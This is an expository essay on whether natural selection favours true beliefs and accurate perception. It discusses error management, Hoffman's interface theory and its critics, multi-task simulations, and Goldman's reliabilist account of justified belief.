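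Haselton and Nettle say that by adopting a belief they mean "behaving or reasoning as if the corresponding proposition were true". Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues (2013) similarly write of biases in "behavior or cognition". McKay and Efferson object that this conflates behaviour with belief. They imagine that the actor George Clooney minds missed opportunities so much more than slaps in the face that he will approach any woman who has at least a 1% chance of being interested. If he knows that 2% of women are interested, he will approach every woman he meets and get slapped 98% of the time without having any inaccurate beliefs.

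McKay and Efferson think a biased belief can be an adaptation, but only if something prevents the brain from forming the beliefs that the evidence supports. An animal that could estimate exactly when an approaching object would arrive would do best to make that estimate and then start moving early. But the nerve tissue needed for good estimates might use too many resources. If estimates will be wrong anyway, they are better too early than too late. Neuhoff's results seem to be better evidence of such a bias than the behaviour of men in bars, because his listeners reported how near the sounds seemed, not just what they would do about them.

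It is hard to design an experiment that separates biased beliefs from biased behaviour. In 2009 Andreas Wilke and Clark Barrett asked people to search for fruit and other things on a computer and to predict, each time, whether they would find something. The sequence was random, yet people tended to predict streaks. Every correct prediction earned the same pay, so unequal costs could not explain the predicted streaks. But McKay and Efferson point out that every way of guessing does equally well on a random sequence, so even people who knew that it was random might have guessed in streaks. A better test would make accurate and biased beliefs lead to different choices, with money at stake. Researchers also have to rule out sources of error other than evolved biases. In *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, Efferson, McKay and Fehr consider both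 people's present incentives and their habit of copying what others choose.

### Finer distinctions and more mistakes

Roche and Sober argue that selection can favour false beliefs for a reason other than caution. If all the animals in a population form beliefs about the same question, and each does better by believing the true answer, then the animals that make the fewest errors are always the fittest. They are not always the fittest when animals differ in which things they try to tell apart.

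Their "safe" frog believes "fly or pellet" whenever either one is in front of it, and eats it. It is never wrong. Their "risky" frog believes either "fly" or "pellet" and eats only what it takes to be a fly, but it sometimes confuses the two. The risky frog is fitter exactly when

cost of eating a pellet × chance of a pellet × share of pellets it recognises > value of a fly × chance of a fly × share of flies it mistakes for pellets

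The left-hand side is the harm the risky frog avoids, and the right-hand side is the food it misses. In an example with invented numbers, each frog meets 100 flies, which provide 2 units of benefit each, and 100 pellets, which do 3 units of harm each. The risky frog misidentifies one in ten of both. The safe frog eats everything, so it gains 200 units and loses 300. The risky frog eats 90 flies and 10 pellets, so it gains 180 and loses 30, although 20 of its beliefs are false.

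Roche and Sober also show that the risky frog can do better than the other frog even if it gets almost everything wrong. In their example, pellets are five times as common as flies, and eating one does 40 times as much harm as eating a fly does good. But pellets then harm both frogs far more than flies benefit them. A frog that believed "fly or pellet" and ate neither would do better than both, again without any false beliefs.

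The risky frog does well because it can often tell flies from pellets, and it would do even better if it did so with fewer mistakes. The safe frog avoids error by forming beliefs with very little content, much as a weather forecaster could by predicting that it will either rain tomorrow or not. Roche and Sober present their result as a possibility and do not claim that any actual species fits it. But they think the conditions for it are common, since many animals live among things that are more often harmful than nutritious. If so, we should expect some false beliefs even in animals that selection has made good at learning about their surroundings.

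### When is it worth keeping track of the world?

Godfrey-Smith distinguishes two ways an alarm can be reliable. It has Cartesian reliability if there is usually a predator when it goes off, and Jamesian reliability if it usually goes off when there is a predator. The names refer to Descartes, who wanted above all to avoid error, and William James, who thought we should also worry about missing truths. The animal that always runs scores 10% on the Cartesian measure and 100% on the Jamesian one. With a limited brain, improving one score often means lowering the other, and which matters more depends on the circumstances. An animal surrounded by poisonous things that look like food needs its "food" signals to be right, while a starving animal with little poison around needs to notice anything edible.

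An animal that runs at every rustle doesn't need to detect what caused it, because its response would be the same. Godfrey-Smith's *Complexity and the Function of Mind in Nature* (1996) proposes that minds exist to help organisms deal with complex environments, meaning those that vary in ways that call for different responses. If one response is best nearly everywhere, or if the available signs are poor, an organism does better to stick to one response than to maintain a brain that tracks the differences.

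In the rustle example, tracking becomes better than always running once the detector misses very few predators. A detector that missed one predator in 100 and went off at half of the harmless rustles would lose 100 on the missed predator and 450 on false alarms. That total of 550 is less than the 900 lost by always running, even though about four in five of the detector's alarms would be false.

A more varied environment can also make it impossible to play safe. The monkeys in the signalling game have to hide under bushes from eagles and climb trees to escape leopards. They cannot protect themselves by assuming the worst, because mistaking an eagle for a leopard may be as deadly as the reverse. Stich's argument works best when a single easy response helps against every danger.

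Nanay thinks that for some inner states, erring in one direction is never safer than erring in another. An animal that can digest only apples, for example, may do well to treat too many things as apples or too few, depending on what else grows nearby. But to eat an apple it must also represent the apple's position, size and weight, and if it gets these wrong it will not eat. Nanay concludes that reliability is always useful in the states that guide movement, which are probably simpler than beliefs. This is plausible for reaching and grasping. Neuhoff's sounds are a harder case, because an estimate of how near something is also guides movement, and there it does seem safer to err in one direction. His argument is strongest where errors in every direction are about equally bad.

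### Are any false beliefs adaptations?

McKay and Dennett looked for false beliefs that selection has favoured for their own effects. A candidate had to be a real belief rather than a cautious way of acting, and the belief itself had to be useful rather than a by-product of a useful mechanism. They found that most of the well-known candidates fail to meet these conditions.

Some delusions seem to protect people from despair. A musician who was paralysed in a car accident became convinced that his former partner was still faithful to him, although she had left him and begun another relationship. The belief may have comforted him, but a comforting belief doesn't necessarily help a person leave more descendants, and his head injuries might explain the delusion.

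Another proposal is that belief in gods who punish wrongdoing stopped our ancestors from cheating when they might have been caught. In an experiment by Jesse Bering and colleagues, students who heard that a ghost had recently been seen in the testing room were less willing to cheat on a computer task. But the experimenters did not record which students believed in ghosts, so the story may have worked through an alief, an automatic response that can occur without belief. McKay and Dennett found no strong evidence that religious belief itself produces such effects.

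The biologist Robert Trivers suggested that people deceive themselves in order to deceive others more convincingly. One objection is that a liar who believes his own lie about where the food is cannot find it himself. McKay and two colleagues also had preliminary evidence that people who scored high on a test of self-deception were, if anything, less trusted than others in a game that required cooperation.

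Placebos come closer, since patients who falsely believe that a sham treatment works often recover faster. The psychologist Nicholas Humphrey suggests that the body holds back its most demanding defences until there are signs that help has arrived. Those signs were usually accurate for our ancestors, so selection favoured the response to them, and the false belief in a sugar pill is a by-product.

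McKay and Dennett accept only one kind of false belief as adaptive, the positive illusion, which is an unrealistically favourable view of oneself, one's future or the people one loves. In one set of studies, 95% of people rated their partner as more intelligent, attractive, warm and funny than the average partner. Such illusions might keep couples together while their children are young. McKay and Dennett also cite a late-1980s study of gay men with AIDS, in which those who most fully accepted that they were dying typically died nine months earlier than those who accepted it least. The difference remained after the researchers allowed for age, time since diagnosis, symptoms and self-reported health.

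This evidence is weaker than it first appears. Some of the men may have accepted that they were dying because they could tell they were getting worse in ways the researchers did not measure. Living longer is also not the same as leaving more descendants, a distinction McKay and Dennett insist on in discussing delusions. Error management theory offers another explanation of optimism, that a failed attempt often does little harm compared with the benefit of success. Jefferson argues that this explanation fits the existing data poorly and that some evidence counts against it.

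McKay and Dennett think the falsity of positive illusions plays no part in their usefulness. A mother who is convinced that her child is exceptional may take better care of the child, whether or not she is right. McKay and Dennett therefore expect selection to have produced tendencies to hold certain beliefs without good evidence, not a tendency to believe falsehoods. For most other beliefs, they think the ones that help survival will usually be the true ones.

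### Overconfidence in a fight

Dominic Johnson and James Fowler made a mathematical case for one positive illusion in *The evolution of overconfidence* (2011). In their model, two individuals want a resource worth r. If only one claims it, that one gets it without a fight. If both claim it, they fight, each loses c, and the stronger one takes the resource. Neither knows exactly how strong the other is, and each claims the resource only if it judges itself stronger. An overconfident individual overestimates its own strength.

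Overconfident individuals get into fights they lose, but they also take resources that nobody else claims and win some fights that a more accurate judge of its own strength would have mistakenly avoided. When the resource is valuable enough compared with the fitness lost by fighting, these gains exceed the losses and the population becomes overconfident. Unbiased individuals do as well only under limited conditions.

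The result depends on the rule individuals use to decide whether to fight. Suppose the resource adds 10 units of fitness, fighting takes away 2, and the rival is certain to claim. An individual with a 30% chance of winning should fight, because it will gain 0.3 × 10 − 2, or 1 unit, on average. But in the model, it will fight only if it wrongly thinks it is the stronger. Overconfidence makes up for a rule that ignores the value of the resource and the harm from fighting. An animal that could weigh these things would fight just as readily with an accurate view of its chances. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues, in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, likewise find such explanations incomplete and ask researchers to separate biases in how animals think from biases in the outcomes. Johnson and Fowler's model could still explain human overconfidence if people deciding whether to compete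 think mainly about who is stronger and little about the stakes.

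## Do evolutionary models show that useful perception drives out accurate perception?

An animal can be overconfident about a fight and still see its rival and the food they both want accurately, but Donald Hoffman thinks natural selection has thoroughly distorted perception too. In his interface theory of perception, he compares what we see to the icons on a computer screen. Clicking on a blue rectangle in the corner of the screen opens a letter, although the file itself is neither blue nor rectangular and isn't in a corner. The icon is useful because it hides the circuits, which nobody could edit by hand. Hoffman holds that colours, shapes and perhaps even space and time likewise guide our actions without resembling whatever lies behind them.

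Most vision scientists agree with Stephen Palmer, who wrote in a 1999 textbook that "visual perception is useful only if it is reasonably accurate". Mark, Marion and Hoffman (2010) quote this claim in *Natural selection and veridical perceptions* and test it with games in which different ways of perceiving compete.

The models represent a way of perceiving as a rule that assigns a percept to each state of the world. A naive realist rule shows everything exactly as it is. A critical realist rule may leave things out, but relations among the percepts reflect relations among the things, so that what looks longer is longer. An interface rule need not preserve any relations, so every critical realist rule is also an interface rule. The models therefore support Hoffman only if the winning rules do not preserve these relations.

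### A glance against a full inspection

In the simplest game, two agents take turns choosing among three territories, each with between 1 and 100 units of food. "Truth" agents see the exact amounts. "Simple" agents see a territory as green if it has more than a certain amount of food and red otherwise, and they choose a green one at random if there is one. Seeing the exact amounts takes longer, so the simple agent always chooses first when the two kinds meet. Truth agents also lose some fitness because they use more energy.

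Simple agents do best with a threshold of 100 ÷ √3, or about 58 units. The table shows how much food each agent then gets on average, without subtracting the energy it uses. When two agents of the same kind meet, each is equally likely to choose first.

| | Against a simple agent | Against a truth agent |
|---|---|---|
| Simple agent gets | 59 | 70 |
| Truth agent gets | 55 | 63 |

Simple agents do better against either opponent, so they take over the population. But this result depends on who chooses first. If a coin toss decided that every time, truth agents would average 65 against simple agents and 63 against truth agents, while simple agents would average 59 and 57 against the same opponents. Truth agents would then take over, unless seeing the exact amounts used up about 6 units.

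Simple agents also see nothing false, since every green territory has more food than every red one. Mark and colleagues class the simple strategy as critical realism. The game shows that agents that see part of the truth can be fitter than agents that see all of it when looking takes time and energy. Hoffman's thesis depends on other games, in which more of a resource is not always better. Mark and colleagues report that interface strategies can drive both kinds of realist to extinction in those games.

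### When more is not better

Berke, Walter-Terrill and colleagues (2022), in *Flexible Goals Require that Inflexible Perceptual Systems Produce Veridical Representations*, describe a frog whose eggs hatch only in water that is neither too salty nor too fresh. Suppose there are eleven levels of salt, and that laying eggs at each level, from the freshest to the saltiest, adds this much fitness:

0, 2, 10, 15, 19, 20, 19, 15, 10, 2, 0

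A rule like this, which assigns a fitness gain to each state of the world, is called a payoff function. Suppose also that the frog can see pools in only two colours. The table compares two ways of using the two colours.

| How the frog sees the pools | Average payoff of red pools | Average payoff of green pools |
|---|---|---|
| Levels 1–5 red, levels 6–11 green | 9.2 | 11 |
| Levels 4–8 green, all others red | 4 | 17.6 |

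The first frog's colours preserve the order of the pools by saltiness, because every green pool is saltier than every red one. The second frog sees the freshest and the saltiest pools as the same, yet it finds much better places for its eggs. If payoffs rose with saltiness, this conflict would not arise, because colours that separated good pools from bad would also separate salty from fresh.

With a third colour, the first frog could choose as well as its rival while still preserving the order of the levels. It could see levels 1–3 as red, 4–8 as green and 9–11 as blue. Hoffman allows for this in *The Interface Theory of Perception* (2016), where he claims only that veridical perceptions are never fitter than perceptions "of equal complexity" that are tuned to fitness.

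Critics have complained that the comparisons favour the interface. In one published example, the boundary between two of the "veridical" organism's categories falls at the peak of the payoff function, so the organism cannot single out the best conditions. Psychonomic Society's *Is Interface Theory a Special Case of Q-morphs or Full-blown Solipsism?*, a commentary on the theory, suggests that moving the categories by half a width would help the organism a good deal. Another critic, Hummel, objected that no perception researcher holds the views that Hoffman and his colleagues refute. They replied, in Psychonomic Society's *Exploring the interface theory of perception*, that they had classified all possible definitions of veridical perception, and that none could compete with an interface sufficiently tuned to fitness. This must be true if the number of percepts is fixed, because "sufficiently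 tuned" means that the percepts group the world in the way that yields the most fitness. A veridical system can at best equal that grouping, but it doesn't follow that the best grouping is usually inaccurate.

In *When Does Less Information Pay?* (2026), Shtraukh-Adamsky, Adamsky and colleagues worked through every possible case in a very small world. It has four equally likely states, 00, 01, 10 and 11, and one of the tasks is to name the first digit. An agent that can only tell the first two states from the last two has one bit of information and is always right. Another agent recognises 01 and 11 exactly but confuses 00 with 10. It has more information, averaging 1.5 bits (two bits half the time and one bit otherwise), but it can be right in at most three of the four states because 00 and 10 have different first digits.

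Removing distinctions never helped by itself, because an agent could ignore any it didn't need. When one agent had all of another's distinctions and some extra ones, it could do better in 90 of 135 comparisons and equally well in the other 45. So an agent with less information has an advantage only if it makes distinctions the other agent doesn't, or if information uses up resources. Nothing reproduces in this model, so it does not test what evolution would do. But it explains the frog result, since neither frog's colours make all the distinctions that the other's do.

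### Three foods and two stimuli

In *Fitness Beats Truth in the Evolution of Perception*, Prakash, Stephens and colleagues offer a theorem instead of simulations. They compare two strategies for choosing between stimuli whose causes are uncertain. An agent using the "Truth" strategy works out which state of the world most probably caused each stimulus, then chooses as if those states were certain. An agent using the "Fitness-only" strategy works out the expected fitness of each stimulus across all the states that might have caused it.

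In their example, an animal has to choose between two stimuli, each of which comes from one of three foods.

| | Food A | Food B | Food C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of all food | 1/7 | 3/7 | 3/7 |
| Fitness gained by eating it | 20 | 4 | 3 |
| Chance that it produces stimulus 1 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 1/4 |
| Chance that it produces stimulus 2 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 3/4 |

Bayes' rule gives the probability of each food once the animal has received a stimulus. For stimulus 1, we multiply each food's share by its chance of producing that stimulus, which gives 1/28 for A, 9/28 for B and 3/28 for C. Dividing each product by their sum, 13/28, gives posterior probabilities of 1/13, 9/13 and 3/13. For stimulus 2, the products are 3/28, 3/28 and 9/28, which add up to 15/28, so the posterior probabilities are 1/5, 1/5 and 3/5.

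The likeliest cause of stimulus 1 is food B, and the likeliest cause of stimulus 2 is food C. B is worth 4 and C only 3, so the Truth agent chooses stimulus 1. But the stimuli are actually worth, on average:

Stimulus 1: (1/13 × 20) + (9/13 × 4) + (3/13 × 3) = 5

Stimulus 2: (1/5 × 20) + (1/5 × 4) + (3/5 × 3) = 6.6

The Fitness-only agent chooses stimulus 2 and gains about a third more. A population of such agents would probably drive the Truth agents to extinction.

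### Which agent deserves the name "Truth"?

Both agents start from the same correct probabilities, but the Truth agent then discards most of them. It treats stimulus 2 as food C, even though it has a one-in-five chance of being the food worth 20. A doctor who sent home everyone with chest pain because heartburn was the most likely cause would make the same mistake, and that mistake would not come from caring too much about the truth.

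An animal that correctly believed there was a one-in-five chance of food A would choose stimulus 2, as the Fitness-only agent does. It would be like the animal that runs from a rustle because it accurately believes there might be a predator. Understood this way, the example shows that acting on all the probabilities is better than acting on a best guess. That is standard advice in decision theory, and it gives no reason to think perception is inaccurate.

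Prakash and colleagues chose their definition because many vision scientists model perception as a search for the most likely scene, and because the most likely scene is the one most often correct. They accept that people seem to see one definite scene, but deny this shows that perception estimates the true state of the world. Either way, someone who sees one definite scene can still allow for other possibilities when acting.

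A Fitness-only animal might not need to represent foods at all. Selection could give it an inborn preference for stimulus 2, and it would do just as well while knowing nothing about A, B or C. This is closer to what Hoffman has in mind. But if food A spoils and becomes worthless, stimulus 1 is worth about 3.5 on average and stimulus 2 only 2.6. An animal that tracks how likely each food is can switch as soon as it learns that A is bad, while one with only the inborn preference will keep choosing stimulus 2 until further experience or selection changes it.

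Prakash and colleagues say the theorem still applies when payoffs change, because both strategies face the same payoff function at any given moment. This is correct if the Fitness-only agent recalculates, but recalculating requires the probabilities of the different foods, so an agent that adapts quickly has to know a good deal about the world. Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues mention two papers on changing environments, by Angelucci and colleagues (2021) and by Mattes (2026), among work suggesting that the outcome depends on conditions the theorem leaves out. Mattes's paper, *The case against The case against reality*, reuses the code and data that Berke and colleagues published.

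Both agents in the theorem receive the same stimuli from the same senses and differ only in how they use those stimuli. The theorem therefore compares two ways of making decisions, not accurate percepts with inaccurate ones. To conclude that our percepts hide the world, Prakash and colleagues add a separate claim from interface theory, that the categories in which we perceive things need not correspond to anything outside us.

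### How often does fitness beat truth?

Part of the theorem is true by definition. A Fitness-only agent chooses the stimulus with the highest average fitness, so no other strategy can choose a better one. What needs proof is how often the two strategies differ. According to Prakash and colleagues, if an animal has n possible percepts, then across all payoff functions and all prior probabilities the chance that Fitness-only strictly dominates Truth is at least

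(n − 3) ÷ (n − 1)

This is 60% for six percepts and 98% for a hundred. It rises towards certainty as the number of percepts grows.

The proof estimates how often both strategies favour the same percept. The 2017 manuscript of the paper, which appeared in a journal in 2021, counts n ways for the strategies to agree, one for each percept, and n(n − 1) ÷ 2 ways to pair percepts, so it puts the chance of agreement at 2 ÷ (n − 1). But n(n − 1) ÷ 2 is the number of pairs of *different* percepts, which leaves out every case of agreement. With two percepts, as in the example of the three foods, the formula gives a probability of 2, which is impossible because probabilities cannot exceed 1.

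If the two strategies each picked a favourite percept independently and at random, they would agree in n of the n² possible combinations. The chance that they differ would then be (n − 1) ÷ n, which is higher than the theorem claims, so correcting the count would not weaken Hoffman's case. The more serious problem is that the choices are not independent. Both strategies use the same payoffs and probabilities, so they will tend to agree.

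In a finite world where each percept has exactly one possible cause, both strategies always make the same choice, whatever the payoffs, because the likeliest cause of a percept is its only cause. With a hundred percepts, the bound implies that the strategies differ at least 98% of the time, but in this world they never differ. How often they differ must depend on how many different states can cause the same percept and how much the payoffs of those states vary, and neither can be worked out from the number of percepts.

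*Further N-Frame networking dynamics of conscious observer-self agents*, a paper by other researchers that builds on Hoffman's theory, nevertheless repeats the bound. It mentions *Euglena*, a single-celled organism with a light-sensitive spot, as a creature with two percepts. For two percepts the bound is −1, which rules nothing out.

### What would an accurate percept be?

Jonathan Cohen made three objections to Hoffman's use of "veridical", which Hoffman summarised in his response on Leiter Reports. The first is that Hoffman's definition counts a percept as accurate only if it is identical to the thing perceived, which is absurd, since seeing a tomato accurately doesn't require having a tomato in one's head. This objection seems fair against naive realism as Mark and colleagues define it, but their critical realism requires only that relations among percepts reflect relations among things,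 as they do for the three-colour frog.

Cohen's second objection is that Hoffman has in fact argued for accurate perception of fitness. If a green pool looks "good for eggs" to the frog, the frog that lumps together fresh and salty water is right about nearly every pool. Even if being good for eggs is not a feature of the water itself, as Hoffman could answer, it is a fact about the water and the frog, just as being poisonous is a fact about certain mushrooms and people.

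The third objection is that we can't judge whether a percept is accurate until we say what it represents. The frog is often wrong if green represents "saltier than average", but usually right if it represents "good for eggs". The same difficulty arose with the frog that snaps at pellets. In the models, percepts count as veridical if they preserve some structure in the world, whatever they represent. This definition is precise, but a system that doesn't meet it may still represent something else accurately.

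Even if the frog's colours do not follow the order of salinity, salinity still exists, and the model depends on some pools having more of it than others. Hoffman's claim that space and time may belong only to our interface goes well beyond what the games show. The Psychonomic Society's *#interfacetheory* adds that we should not count our inability to see X-rays, or to judge the true size of clouds, as evidence that perception is inaccurate. These are limits on what we perceive, which instruments can partly overcome and critical realists have always accepted.

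### Too much, too little

Dalla Riva's *Between Interface and Truth* recounts an objection that the vision scientist Barton Anderson made in 2015. Hoffman often points out that both too little and too much water or salt are harmful. Anderson replied that this is why an animal needs to perceive the amount. Besides picking the best available conditions, animals act to keep their bodies in balance, and to do that they must know whether they need more or less of something. If too much salt and too little salt felt the same, an animal would know that something was wrong but not whether to look for salt or for water.

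Hoffman could give the animal one percept for "too little" and another for "too much", since they call for different actions. But "too little", "right" and "too much" follow the same order as the amounts of salt, so an interface that included all three would be veridical in the critical realist's sense. Anderson's argument applies less well to the egg-laying frog if it can only accept or reject a pool, but it does apply if the frog can swim towards fresher or saltier water.

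Martínez's paper *Usefulness Drives Representations to Truth* presents a family of counterexamples to interface theory. According to Shtraukh-Adamsky and colleagues, they involve information that is useful only when an animal combines several signals. One of the tasks in the four-state world has this feature. It is to say whether the two digits are different. An agent that knows only the first digit can do no better than chance, and neither can an agent that knows only the second, but an agent that knows both is always right. A sense organ that detects a single digit cannot be tuned to the payoff, because the digit by itself has no connection with the payoff. It can contribute only by reporting the digit correctly. (An organ that could respond to both digits at once might report "same" or "different" and nothing else, so the point depends on how the senses divide up the work.)

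### One pair of eyes for many tasks

The early simulations gave each animal only one task. But the frog that needs moderately salty water for its eggs may also eat fly larvae, which live in fresh water. If it sees fresh and very salty pools as the same colour, it can choose the right pool for its eggs but may fail to find food. In 2012 Hoffman and Manish Singh considered whether having many tasks would make perception more accurate. They saw "no principled reason why" it should, but left the question open until someone built detailed models.

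Berke and colleagues built such a model by altering the earlier simulations. Each agent's genes determined whether it saw each of eleven amounts of a resource as red or green. They called a system veridical if the colours changed at no more than one point along the scale, as when amounts 1–5 look red and 6–11 look green. Each simulation began with 1,000 agents whose colours were random. In every generation the agents made 100 choices, each with two to eleven options. An agent always knew which task it faced, worked out which colour was better for that task, and took something of that colour. Agents with higher total payoffs had more offspring, which inherited their colours with occasional mutations.

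An agent could respond to red differently in different tasks, but it could not change what looked red. This assumption reflects the view that perception is "cognitively impenetrable", meaning that goals and beliefs do not alter how things look. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal even to someone who has just measured them. Some experiments had suggested that hills look steeper to people wearing heavy backpacks, but the effect disappeared when researchers gave participants another explanation for the backpack. Berke and colleagues acknowledge that the view is controversial. If it is wrong, an animal might avoid the conflict between its tasks by using a different interface for each.

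They ran 1,000 simulations of 1,500 generations for each number of payoff functions. The table shows how often the most common system at the end was veridical.

| Number of payoff functions | Simulations in which a veridical system dominated |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 5 | 12% |
| 200 | more than half |
| 2,000 | 97% |

The 8% with a single payoff function were mostly accidents, in which the best amounts happened to lie near one end of the scale. Berke and colleagues drew the payoff functions at random, so many of the two thousand tasks were alike. In further simulations with only two tasks, veridical systems dominated every time if the payoff functions overlapped by about a tenth, and 91% of the time if they overlapped by about half. When the two functions were nearly identical, interfaces that did not preserve the order won 90% of the time. Veridical systems succeeded even though they made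 up only about 1% of the possible systems, and so about 1% of the first generation.

They succeeded because neighbouring amounts usually had similar payoffs. A system that groups 1 with 11 suits a task in which only the middle amounts are good, but it does badly at most other tasks, while grouping neighbours works reasonably well for nearly all tasks. Berke and colleagues point out that if neighbouring amounts had unrelated payoffs, no system would have an advantage. They also think an animal with more dimensions of perception than tasks could devote one dimension to each task. A frog could then have one sense for egg water and another for larva water, and neither would need to be veridical.

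They conclude that human beings, who have an enormous number of goals, "perceive the world as it is, after all". This is a much stronger claim than their results support. In the simulations with 2,000 tasks, 82% of the surviving agents divided the scale as evenly as they could, into five amounts and six. Such an agent can tell only whether an amount is small or large. This very limited accuracy does refute the claim that selection generally destroys order.

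### Which distinctions does selection keep?

In March 2026 Dalla Riva proved a theorem that explains these results and clarifies how much accuracy to expect. It also assumes that an animal has one set of percepts for all its tasks. To compare any two states of the world, we square the difference between their payoffs in each task and average the squares over all the tasks, giving more weight to tasks that matter more. If the average is zero, the two states have the same payoff in every task. If it is greater than zero, an animal that sees them as the same will sometimes misjudge what they are worth.

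Suppose a frog lives among three kinds of pool, all equally common, and its two tasks have these invented payoffs.

| Task | Fresh | Medium | Salty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laying eggs | 0 | 10 | 0 |
| Finding larvae | 10 | 4 | 0 |

If the frog only lays eggs, fresh and salty pools have the same payoff, so it loses nothing by seeing them as the same, as in Hoffman's interface. If the two tasks matter equally, the average squared difference in payoff is 50 between fresh and salty pools, 58 between medium and salty, and 68 between fresh and medium. None of these is zero, so the frog needs three percepts to estimate every payoff correctly. The theorem holds for any number of states and tasks. An animal can estimate payoffs without error exactly when its percepts merge only states that have the same payoff in every task, apart from tasks too rare to have any weight. New tasks can add to the distinctions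 the animal needs but can't remove any.

An animal may have too few percepts for all these distinctions. If the frog has only two, it does best to merge the pair with the smallest difference. That pair is fresh and salty, so selection favours the interface even though the frog has two tasks. But if finding larvae matters three times as much as laying eggs, the differences become 75 for fresh and salty, 37 for medium and salty, and 52 for fresh and medium. The frog should then merge medium and salty pools, which preserves the order. Selection can therefore favour either kind of system in the same pond, depending on how much each task matters and how many percepts the frog can have.

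Dalla Riva also proves that a population will evolve towards the best percepts its mutations can reach. But the proof defines success as estimating payoffs accurately, while how many offspring an animal has depends on whether it makes good choices. If the frog never had to choose between two pools with slightly different payoffs, and would treat both the same way, perceiving them as the same would count as an error but do no harm. Dalla Riva intends the mathematics to cover more than animals, including neural networks that learn a single representation for many tasks.

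The theorem does not require percepts to relate to one another in any particular way. A frog that saw fresh pools as green, medium ones as red and salty ones as blue would count as fully veridical, and so would a frog with the same three colours in any other order. Hoffman could accept such colours as a good interface, since a computer may also have a different icon for every file. Much of the apparent conflict between these results comes from their different definitions.

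| Work | What counts as "truth" or "veridical" |
|---|---|
| Mark and colleagues | Seeing exact amounts (naive realism), or having percepts whose relations reflect those in the world (critical realism) |
| Prakash and colleagues | Acting on the single likeliest state of the world |
| Berke and colleagues | Having colours that preserve the order of the amounts |
| Dalla Riva | Having different percepts for any two states that the animal's tasks distinguish |

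On the last definition, selection favours accurate perception when an animal has many tasks and enough percepts, but only accuracy about differences that can affect the animal's success. People can tell ripe fruit from unripe at a glance, but they had no comparable reason to evolve the ability to see whether an object is mostly empty space.

### Does interface theory undermine itself?

Hoffman's argument starts from evolution, which scientists learned about by looking at fossils, finches and the results of breeding, and by reading each other's work. If perception does not show us what the world is like, it is hard to see why anyone should trust this evidence. The title of one Psychonomic Society commentary raises a different worry, whether the theory is "full-blown solipsism".

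Interface theory is not solipsism, the view that nothing exists beyond one's own perceptions. Mark and colleagues list the two as separate positions, and interface theory requires an outside world for the interface to hide. The worry about the evidence for evolution is harder to dismiss. Prakash and colleagues rely on "universal Darwinism", the idea that natural selection is an abstract process that can occur wherever things vary, pass on their features and differ in how many copies they leave. The mathematics would therefore hold even if animals and genes were only icons. But mathematics alone cannot show that our own minds came about by natural selection. The reasons for believing that they did are observations of animals, genes and fossils.

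Hoffman could instead present the argument as a *reductio ad absurdum*. He would start by assuming that perception shows us the world, including the evidence for evolution. If evolution then implies that perception does not show us the world, he would conclude that the starting assumption is false. This reasoning is consistent, but it shows only that at least one of the argument's assumptions is false, and these include the models' assumption that animals have only one payoff function. It is more reasonable to doubt that assumption than to doubt that animals exist. Berke and colleagues gave the agents more than one task and reached the opposite result from Hoffman's models.

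A more limited version of interface theory avoids this problem. Berke and colleagues suggest that the theory may be right about animals with very few goals, such as a dung beetle that wants only one thing from its ball of dung. Biologists could use their own eyes and instruments to discover that a beetle perceives quite different things as the same. They would be relying on human perception being more accurate than the beetle's.

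## Is a reliable way of forming beliefs enough for knowledge?

A biologist who looks closely at a beetle and a gambler who feels certain about the next card may both end up with true beliefs, but only the biologist seems to know anything. One difference is that looking closely usually leads to true beliefs, while feeling certain about cards usually does not. Reliabilists think this difference justifies the biologist's belief. If they are right, a brain can have knowledge even if it did not evolve to acquire it.

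### Goldman's theory of justified belief

Goldman (1979), in *What Is Justified Belief?*, compared ways of forming beliefs that people ordinarily trust with ways that they don't. Wishful thinking, guesswork and hasty generalisation often lead to error, while perception, memory and good reasoning mostly lead to truth. He concluded that a belief is justified if a reliable process caused it. By a process he meant something in the nervous system that turns inputs, such as signals from the eyes, into beliefs. In the simplest version, its reliability is a ratio:

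reliability = true beliefs it produces ÷ all beliefs it produces

Goldman thought the ordinary idea of justification was too vague to settle exactly what share of the beliefs a process produces must be true for those beliefs to be justified. The share need not be 100%, so a justified belief can be false. Justification also comes in degrees. Someone who sees a mountain goat from 30 yards away is more justified in believing it is a goat than someone who glimpses it in the distance, because beliefs formed from a good close look are more often true.

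Reasoning needs a different test, since even good reasoning can lead to false conclusions if it starts from false beliefs. A process is conditionally reliable if its conclusions are mostly true when the beliefs it starts from are true. A conclusion is justified if such a process produced it from justified beliefs.

Goldman's theory makes justification depend on a belief's history. Suppose a woman learned a date from a good textbook and has long forgotten the book. She can't defend her belief, but on this theory it is still justified if her memory is reliable. Goldman also thought that animals and young children can have justified beliefs, although they have no views about where their beliefs come from.

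A reliable process is not always enough, however. In one of Goldman's examples, Jones has accurate memories of being seven. His parents, whom he has every reason to trust, tell him that he had amnesia that year and that these memories are almost all false. They are lying, but Jones ignores them for no good reason and goes on believing what he remembers. His memory is as reliable as ever, yet he no longer seems justified. Goldman therefore proposed, roughly, that a belief is justified if:

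1. a reliable process produced it, and
2. the believer had no other reliable process available that would have led them to give it up.

Jones fails the second condition because he could have taken his parents' testimony into account. By "available" processes, Goldman mainly meant recalling and weighing evidence one already has, not gathering more.

Knowledge also requires that the belief be true, and not just by luck. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology*, Goldman's *Epistemology and Cognition* (1986) combines two kinds of reliability in its account of knowledge. Global reliability covers all or many uses of a process, while local reliability covers only situations closely related to the current one. Reading clocks is globally reliable, but someone who reads the right time off a stopped clock would have been wrong five minutes later, so their method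 is not locally reliable.

### What this means for an evolved brain

Neither condition depends on what a process is for. Suppose selection favoured sharp eyesight in an ancestral population only because it helped individuals find mates. If the same eyesight also produced mostly true beliefs about rivers and stones, those beliefs would be justified.

Helping an animal survive does not make a belief justified either. Suppose an animal runs from every rustle because it believes a predator is there, and nine in ten of these beliefs are false. None of them is justified, however many lives they save. Whether an evolved brain has knowledge therefore depends on how often its ways of forming beliefs produce true ones, and the answer may differ from one topic to another.

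On this theory, the islanders with an inborn aversion to red berries know that the berries are poisonous. The migrants are a harder case for a reliabilist. Their beliefs match the berries on their new island only by coincidence, but those beliefs are also mostly true and will remain so as long as the plants don't change. A reliabilist must either accept that the migrants know which berries are poisonous or explain why other islands, where the colours do not match the dangers, should count against them.

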